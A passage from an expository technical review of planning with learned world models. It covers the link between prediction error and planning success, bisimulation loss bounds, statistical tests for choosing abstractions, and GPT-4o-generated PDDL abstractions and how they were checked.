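Cheung and He also tested the PushT models after each epoch. The first epoch cut prediction error by 32 per cent and raised planning success from 90.0 to 94.4 per cent. The next four cut the remaining error by 11 per cent, but success ended at 94.7 per cent. Across the 15 models saved after the first epoch or later, the correlation between error and success was −0.01. Cheung and He conclude that the benefit of better prediction levels off after one epoch.

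They considered whether the tasks had become too easy to show further gains. On tasks that started where training data were sparse, success began at 80 per cent, rose to 89 per cent after the first epoch and ended at 88 per cent, so these tasks still left room for improvement.

However, this conclusion is stronger than the data allow. If success had continued to rise in proportion to the fall in error, the last four epochs would have added only about 1.1 percentage points. That is less than the standard error of one set of 50 attempts, which is about 4 points when the success rate is 90 per cent and 7 when it is 50 per cent. The correlation is also imprecise, since its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.5 to +0.5 even if the 15 models were independent. The PushT results are therefore compatible with either a levelling off or a small, steady gain.

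More attempts would help, but a simple comparison would need more than 3,000 for each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 90 to 92 per cent. Pairing the attempts, as Cheung and He did, reduces that number. Single runs are especially unreliable. The unmodified OGBench-Cube model succeeded on between 58 and 84 per cent of tasks, depending only on the seed.

### Why a better predictor can plan worse

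In a hypothetical example, model A's estimate of a robot's position is off by 1 cm everywhere. Model B's is off by 0.3 cm on 98 per cent of steps and by 5 cm on the other 2 per cent, which are all near a doorway. Model B has the lower average error, 0.39 cm, but if the doorway leaves 2 cm to spare, the robot hits the frame when it follows B's plans and gets through when it follows A's.

A planner also chains many predictions and tries sequences of actions unlike any in the training data. It looks for the sequence with the best predicted result, so the optimizer's curse applies here too. Cheung and He suggest some of these explanations but did not test them. They think the most promising measure to try next is the error over a whole sequence of predictions.

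A builder can measure prediction error before the robot starts work, using only recorded images and actions, plus true positions if the error should be in physical units. Planning success is closer to decision quality, but measuring it takes hundreds of attempts, which a builder can run before release but a robot with a new task and a deadline can't.

A shortage of nearby training data may be a useful warning, and a robot can check for it immediately. In PushT, the original model succeeded 18 points more often on tasks that started in data-rich areas than in data-poor ones, although the interval runs from 2 to 39 points. Retraining with more examples from the data-poor areas did not detectably improve planning.

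### A bound on the loss from merging states

Average prediction error can be low even when a model makes a large mistake in one place. Bisimulation instead requires every merged state to meet a condition. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (Huang, Freed and Choset, 2026) explains that in an exact bisimulation, two states can be merged into the same block only if every action gives the same reward in both and the same probability of moving to each block. Merging such states loses nothing, but few states match exactly in practice.

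An approximate bisimulation allows small differences between the states in a block. The usual analysis discounts a reward k steps away by a factor of γ^k, where γ is below 1. An action's value is then its immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. Let e be the largest error in this value, over all states and actions, from replacing a state's own reward and transitions with its block's averages for one step. The next blocks' values come from the merged model.

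Let D be the largest gap between a state's true optimal value and the value of its block. The current step contributes at most e to this gap. The next state's value can be wrong by at most D, but it counts only γ times as much. Therefore

D ≤ e + γD, so D ≤ e / (1 − γ)

The same argument applies to the merged model's prediction for its own policy, so that policy can fall short of the best one by at most 2e/(1 − γ). *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2026) also gives this bound and adds terms for an imperfect planner and for errors in a learned model.

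A constructed example reaches the bound exactly. It has two states, and the agent always stays in the one where it starts. In the first state, action 1 earns 0.1 per step and action 2 earns nothing. In the second, these rewards are swapped. Merging the states with equal weights makes both actions appear to earn 0.05, so e = 0.05. If the agent always picks action 2, it loses 0.1 per step in the first state. With γ = 0.9, the total loss is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, which equals the bound of 2 × 0.05/(1 − 0.9).

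### When the bound is too loose

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), so a bound at or above that is useless. Suppose that merging leaves every reward unchanged but sends 1 per cent of the probability to the wrong blocks. The value of a wrong block could be anywhere from 0 to that maximum, so e can be as high as γ × 0.01/(1 − γ).

| Discount γ | Highest possible total | Largest e | Bound on the loss | Bound as a share of the highest total |
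|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.09 | 1.8 | 18% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.19 | 7.6 | 38% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 | 198 | 198% |

At γ = 0.99, rewards a hundred steps away still count for more than a third of their value. The bound on the loss from a 1 per cent error is then twice the most the agent could earn, which is too loose to show whether the abstraction is good, though it may still be excellent.

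Other bounds are looser because they assume less. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) limits only how much each reward and transition probability may differ. Its bound grows with the number of states in the full problem. With 1,000 states and γ = 0.9, it becomes useless once the differences reach about 0.000006. The bound in *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (2018) grows with the number of merged states instead. With ten merged states, it remains informative up to differences of about 0.0055.

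All these bounds require knowing the largest difference between merged states anywhere in the problem. A program has to examine the full model to find it, or someone has to prove an upper limit on it from the way the problem is built. The program doesn't have to solve the full model, which can save a great deal of time. But an agent with only recorded data can't be sure it has seen the worst case, so for a learned model the bound is rarely available before a deadline.

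Builders can still use bisimulation during training. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) describes a model that learns latent states using a version of bisimulation without rewards. Its latent space is a tenth the size of an earlier model's, so planning takes less computation. Without rewards, however, its error bound grows with the number of planned steps.

### Longer actions, simpler states

Huang and colleagues apply bisimulation to skills, which are actions that last for many steps and correct small disturbances. In their example, a driver who plans turn by turn has to remember which lane the car is in, but a driver with a single skill for the whole trip to the grocery store needs only a rough location. They prove that joining skills into longer ones never requires a more detailed state and may allow a simpler one.

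In a made-up example with γ = 0.99 and skills of 20 steps, the discount per skill is 0.99^20 ≈ 0.82. If merging still sends only 1 per cent of the probability to the wrong blocks per skill, the bound falls from 198 to 9 per cent of the highest total. If the skill doesn't correct errors and they build up to 18 per cent over the 20 steps, the bound is 164 per cent, which is again too large to be useful.

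In navigation tests, the planner needed less information in its abstract state as the skills got longer. On a second set of tasks, which also included moving objects, the method had the second-best average rank against six methods that don't plan with a model. The proofs compare the resulting policy only with the best one that uses the same skills, so they don't cover the loss from having poor skills.

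### When data are scarce

A finer model is not always better, even when solving it takes no time, because it divides the available data among more states. Suppose a robot chooses between two routes on ten equally common types of day. The first route is better by 0.3 points on nine types and worse by 0.3 on the tenth. Individual results vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The robot can merge all the types or keep separate averages for each.

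| Trials of each route on each type of day | Average loss, types merged | Average loss, types separate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.041 | 0.075 |
| 37 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.005 |

The merged model's loss can't fall below 0.030, because it always gets the tenth type wrong. But it pools ten times as many results, so it quickly learns that the first route is usually better. With only ten trials per type, the separate averages give the wrong route a quarter of the time.

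Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, developed a statistical test for making this choice. It compares a coarse abstraction with a finer one that splits its blocks, and uses a fixed set of recorded states, actions, rewards and next states:

1. Estimate the coarse model from the data and solve it, which gives a value for each action in each state.
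2. Estimate the rewards and transitions of the fine model, but don't solve it.
3. Use the fine model to recalculate every value one step ahead.
4. If any value changes by at least a set threshold, choose the fine model. Otherwise choose the coarse one.

If the coarse model loses nothing, the recalculation should change its values only because of random variation in the data. With rewards between 0 and 1, the threshold is

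2/(1 − γ) × √(ln(6NA/δ) / (2n))

where N is the number of states in the fine model, A the number of actions, n the number of records for the least-tried combination of state and action, and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The threshold falls as data accumulate, so the test tends to start with the coarse model and switch later.

The test is cautious. With γ = 0.9, 100 fine states, four actions and δ = 0.05, the threshold is 4.6 when n is 100, although no value can exceed 10. If n is below 22, the threshold is above 10, so the test can never choose the fine model.

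Jiang and colleagues prove that the chosen abstraction's loss bound is within a factor of the better candidate's, where the factor grows with 1/(1 − γ). But the bound has the weakness described above. In the same example, even a fine model with no merging error would need about 194,000 records of its least-tried combination before its bound fell below 10. The result therefore supports the logic of the test more than any particular choice, and the paper reports no experiments.

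The guarantee still holds for several abstractions, each a refinement of the last, if the program compares them from coarse to fine. Jiang and colleagues also explain why it is hard to check the candidates' policies on a second set of records instead. Using only the records whose decisions match the policy, as Bastani and colleagues recommend, leaves few records over many steps. If the recorded actions were random, with four options at each of ten steps, about one record in a million would match. Another method builds a full model from the second set, but there is usually too little data for that, which is why the agent needed an abstraction.

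The test needs enough records but no expert, simulator or reference model. It also requires solving only the coarse model, so an agent may be able to finish it before a deadline if the data are ready. But it doesn't account for how long each model takes to solve, so an agent in a hurry might have to keep the coarse model even when the test favours the fine one.

### Learning the choice from rewards

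Van Seijen and colleagues avoid a separate test by treating the choice of abstraction as an internal action. In the route example, the robot would first choose whether to merge the types of day, then choose a route, and use the resulting reward to learn about both choices. They prove that, under certain conditions, solving this enlarged problem gives both the best abstraction and the best policy for it. The candidate abstractions can use different combinations of variables, so one doesn't have to be a refinement of another.

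Rewards measure decision quality directly, but they are noisy, so small differences are hard to detect. After 100 trials per type, keeping the types separate earns an average of 0.025 more reward per decision than merging them. A robot that compared only the average rewards of the two models would need about 25,000 decisions with each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference. The robot can use its learned choice immediately for a familiar kind of decision, but for a new kind it has to act many times, sometimes with the worse abstraction, before it learns which is better.

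### Abstractions written by language models

The methods above choose among existing abstractions, but a language model can write a new one for a particular purpose. Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, tested this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They gave it a detailed planning problem, a short description and an instruction about what to abstract. The problem was written in PDDL, a standard language that lists the facts each action requires and changes.

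In one problem, a traveller can book a hotel or an Airbnb, and a flight or a train. GPT-4o should replace these four booking actions with two when asked to abstract over the kinds of transport and accommodation. In another problem, it should combine entering a username and entering a password into a single "login" action. The prompts told the model to act as a PDDL expert and to simplify the general description first, then the particular problem. Some also included a worked example.

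Banihashemi and colleagues ran GPT-4o five times on each of 35 problems. A program called VAL checked the syntax of the answers, and a planner called Fast Downward tried to find a plan. Human experts then compared each answer with a correct one prepared in advance. They scored how many of the required changes it had made and how much it had correctly left unchanged. The averages below give each problem equal weight.

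| Kind of abstraction | Problems | Required changes made correctly | Rightly left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a detail, such as a room's view | 10 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Merge alternative actions, no worked example | 8 | 91% | 95% |
| Merge alternative actions, with a worked example | 8 | 97% | 96% |
| Merge a sequence of actions | 11 | 80% | 91% |
| Merge alternative sequences, such as teaching online or on campus | 6 | 61% | 97% |

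These percentages count parts of a model, not complete models. A score of 80 per cent may mean that fewer than four models in five were usable, because one missing requirement can make a plan impossible. The score can also understate how usable the models are. In most of the tests on merging a sequence, GPT-4o abstracted the actions correctly and the planner found the right plan, and a common fault was keeping more facts than necessary. Newer language models would probably score higher, but their answers still need checking.

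VAL and Fast Downward can run as soon as GPT-4o has written its answer and need only the files, but they are weak tests of an abstraction's quality. Suppose the "login" action accepts any valid username with any valid password. VAL would report no errors and Fast Downward would find a plan, but the plan would fail whenever the username and password didn't match. For the hardest kind of abstraction, Fast Downward also detected only about a quarter as many syntax errors as VAL.

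A stronger test is soundness, which means that every plan that works in the abstraction corresponds to a sequence of detailed actions that also works. To check this, a program needs a mapping from each abstract action to the detailed actions that carry it out. Banihashemi and colleagues did not ask GPT-4o for this mapping and did not check soundness formally, though they expect a program could do so for problems of this type. Their human experts used a correct answer written in advance, which an agent facing a new problem wouldn't have. Even a sound abstraction may lead to a poor decision, because a plan that can be carried out may still take a lot of time or resources.

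Holt and colleagues' agent instead uses a language model to add details. After each attempt at a task, the model suggests short facts, such as the position of a hole in a frozen lake. The agent replays the attempt and keeps a fact if it makes the model's predictions more accurate. This check needs no expert, but it relies on the same proxy that failed in TwoRoom, and it tests each fact on the same attempt it came from. It also happens after the attempt ends, so it can help only with the next one. On text-based tasks, the agent earned more reward than several agents that searched without such facts.

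### Checking a model built for one task

*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a dissertation on robots whose behaviour people can check, addresses the same problem for physical tasks. For example, when someone asks a robot to bring the red book from the table to the sofa without entering part of the room, the robot builds a small model with the book, the table, the sofa and the forbidden area. A program can then check whether every step of the plan obeys the instruction.

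The result depends on the model being accurate. In a hypothetical variation of the example, a vase stands on the book, but the robot's model leaves it out. The plan still passes the check, and the robot breaks the vase. Quartey therefore describes the aim as behaviour that people can assess "under the assumptions of their models".

He divides the problem into three questions. Did the robot understand the request? Did its actions have the intended effects? Does its picture of the world still match reality? A different system addresses each:

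- LIMP turns an instruction into explicit requirements and a map for that task, which a person can inspect before the robot moves.
- PACTS trains skills that predict their own effects, such as whether the robot is now holding the book, so that it can notice a failure and plan again.
- REALM updates a three-dimensional scene after the robot moves something, because the robot's own actions can make its map out of date.

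The first check needs a person, though not necessarily an expert, and can be done before the deadline if someone is available. Checking an action's effects requires carrying out the action, which is too late if it can't be undone. Checking the map requires new observations, which may use up time the robot needs for the task.

None of these checks directly tests whether the model omits a detail that would change the best plan. A partial test would be to add a suspect detail, such as whatever is standing on the book, and see whether the plan changes. This is a small version of the refinement that Poh and Horvitz proposed for the party. The test takes one more run of the planner, but something outside the model, such as a camera image or a person's warning, has to suggest which detail to add.
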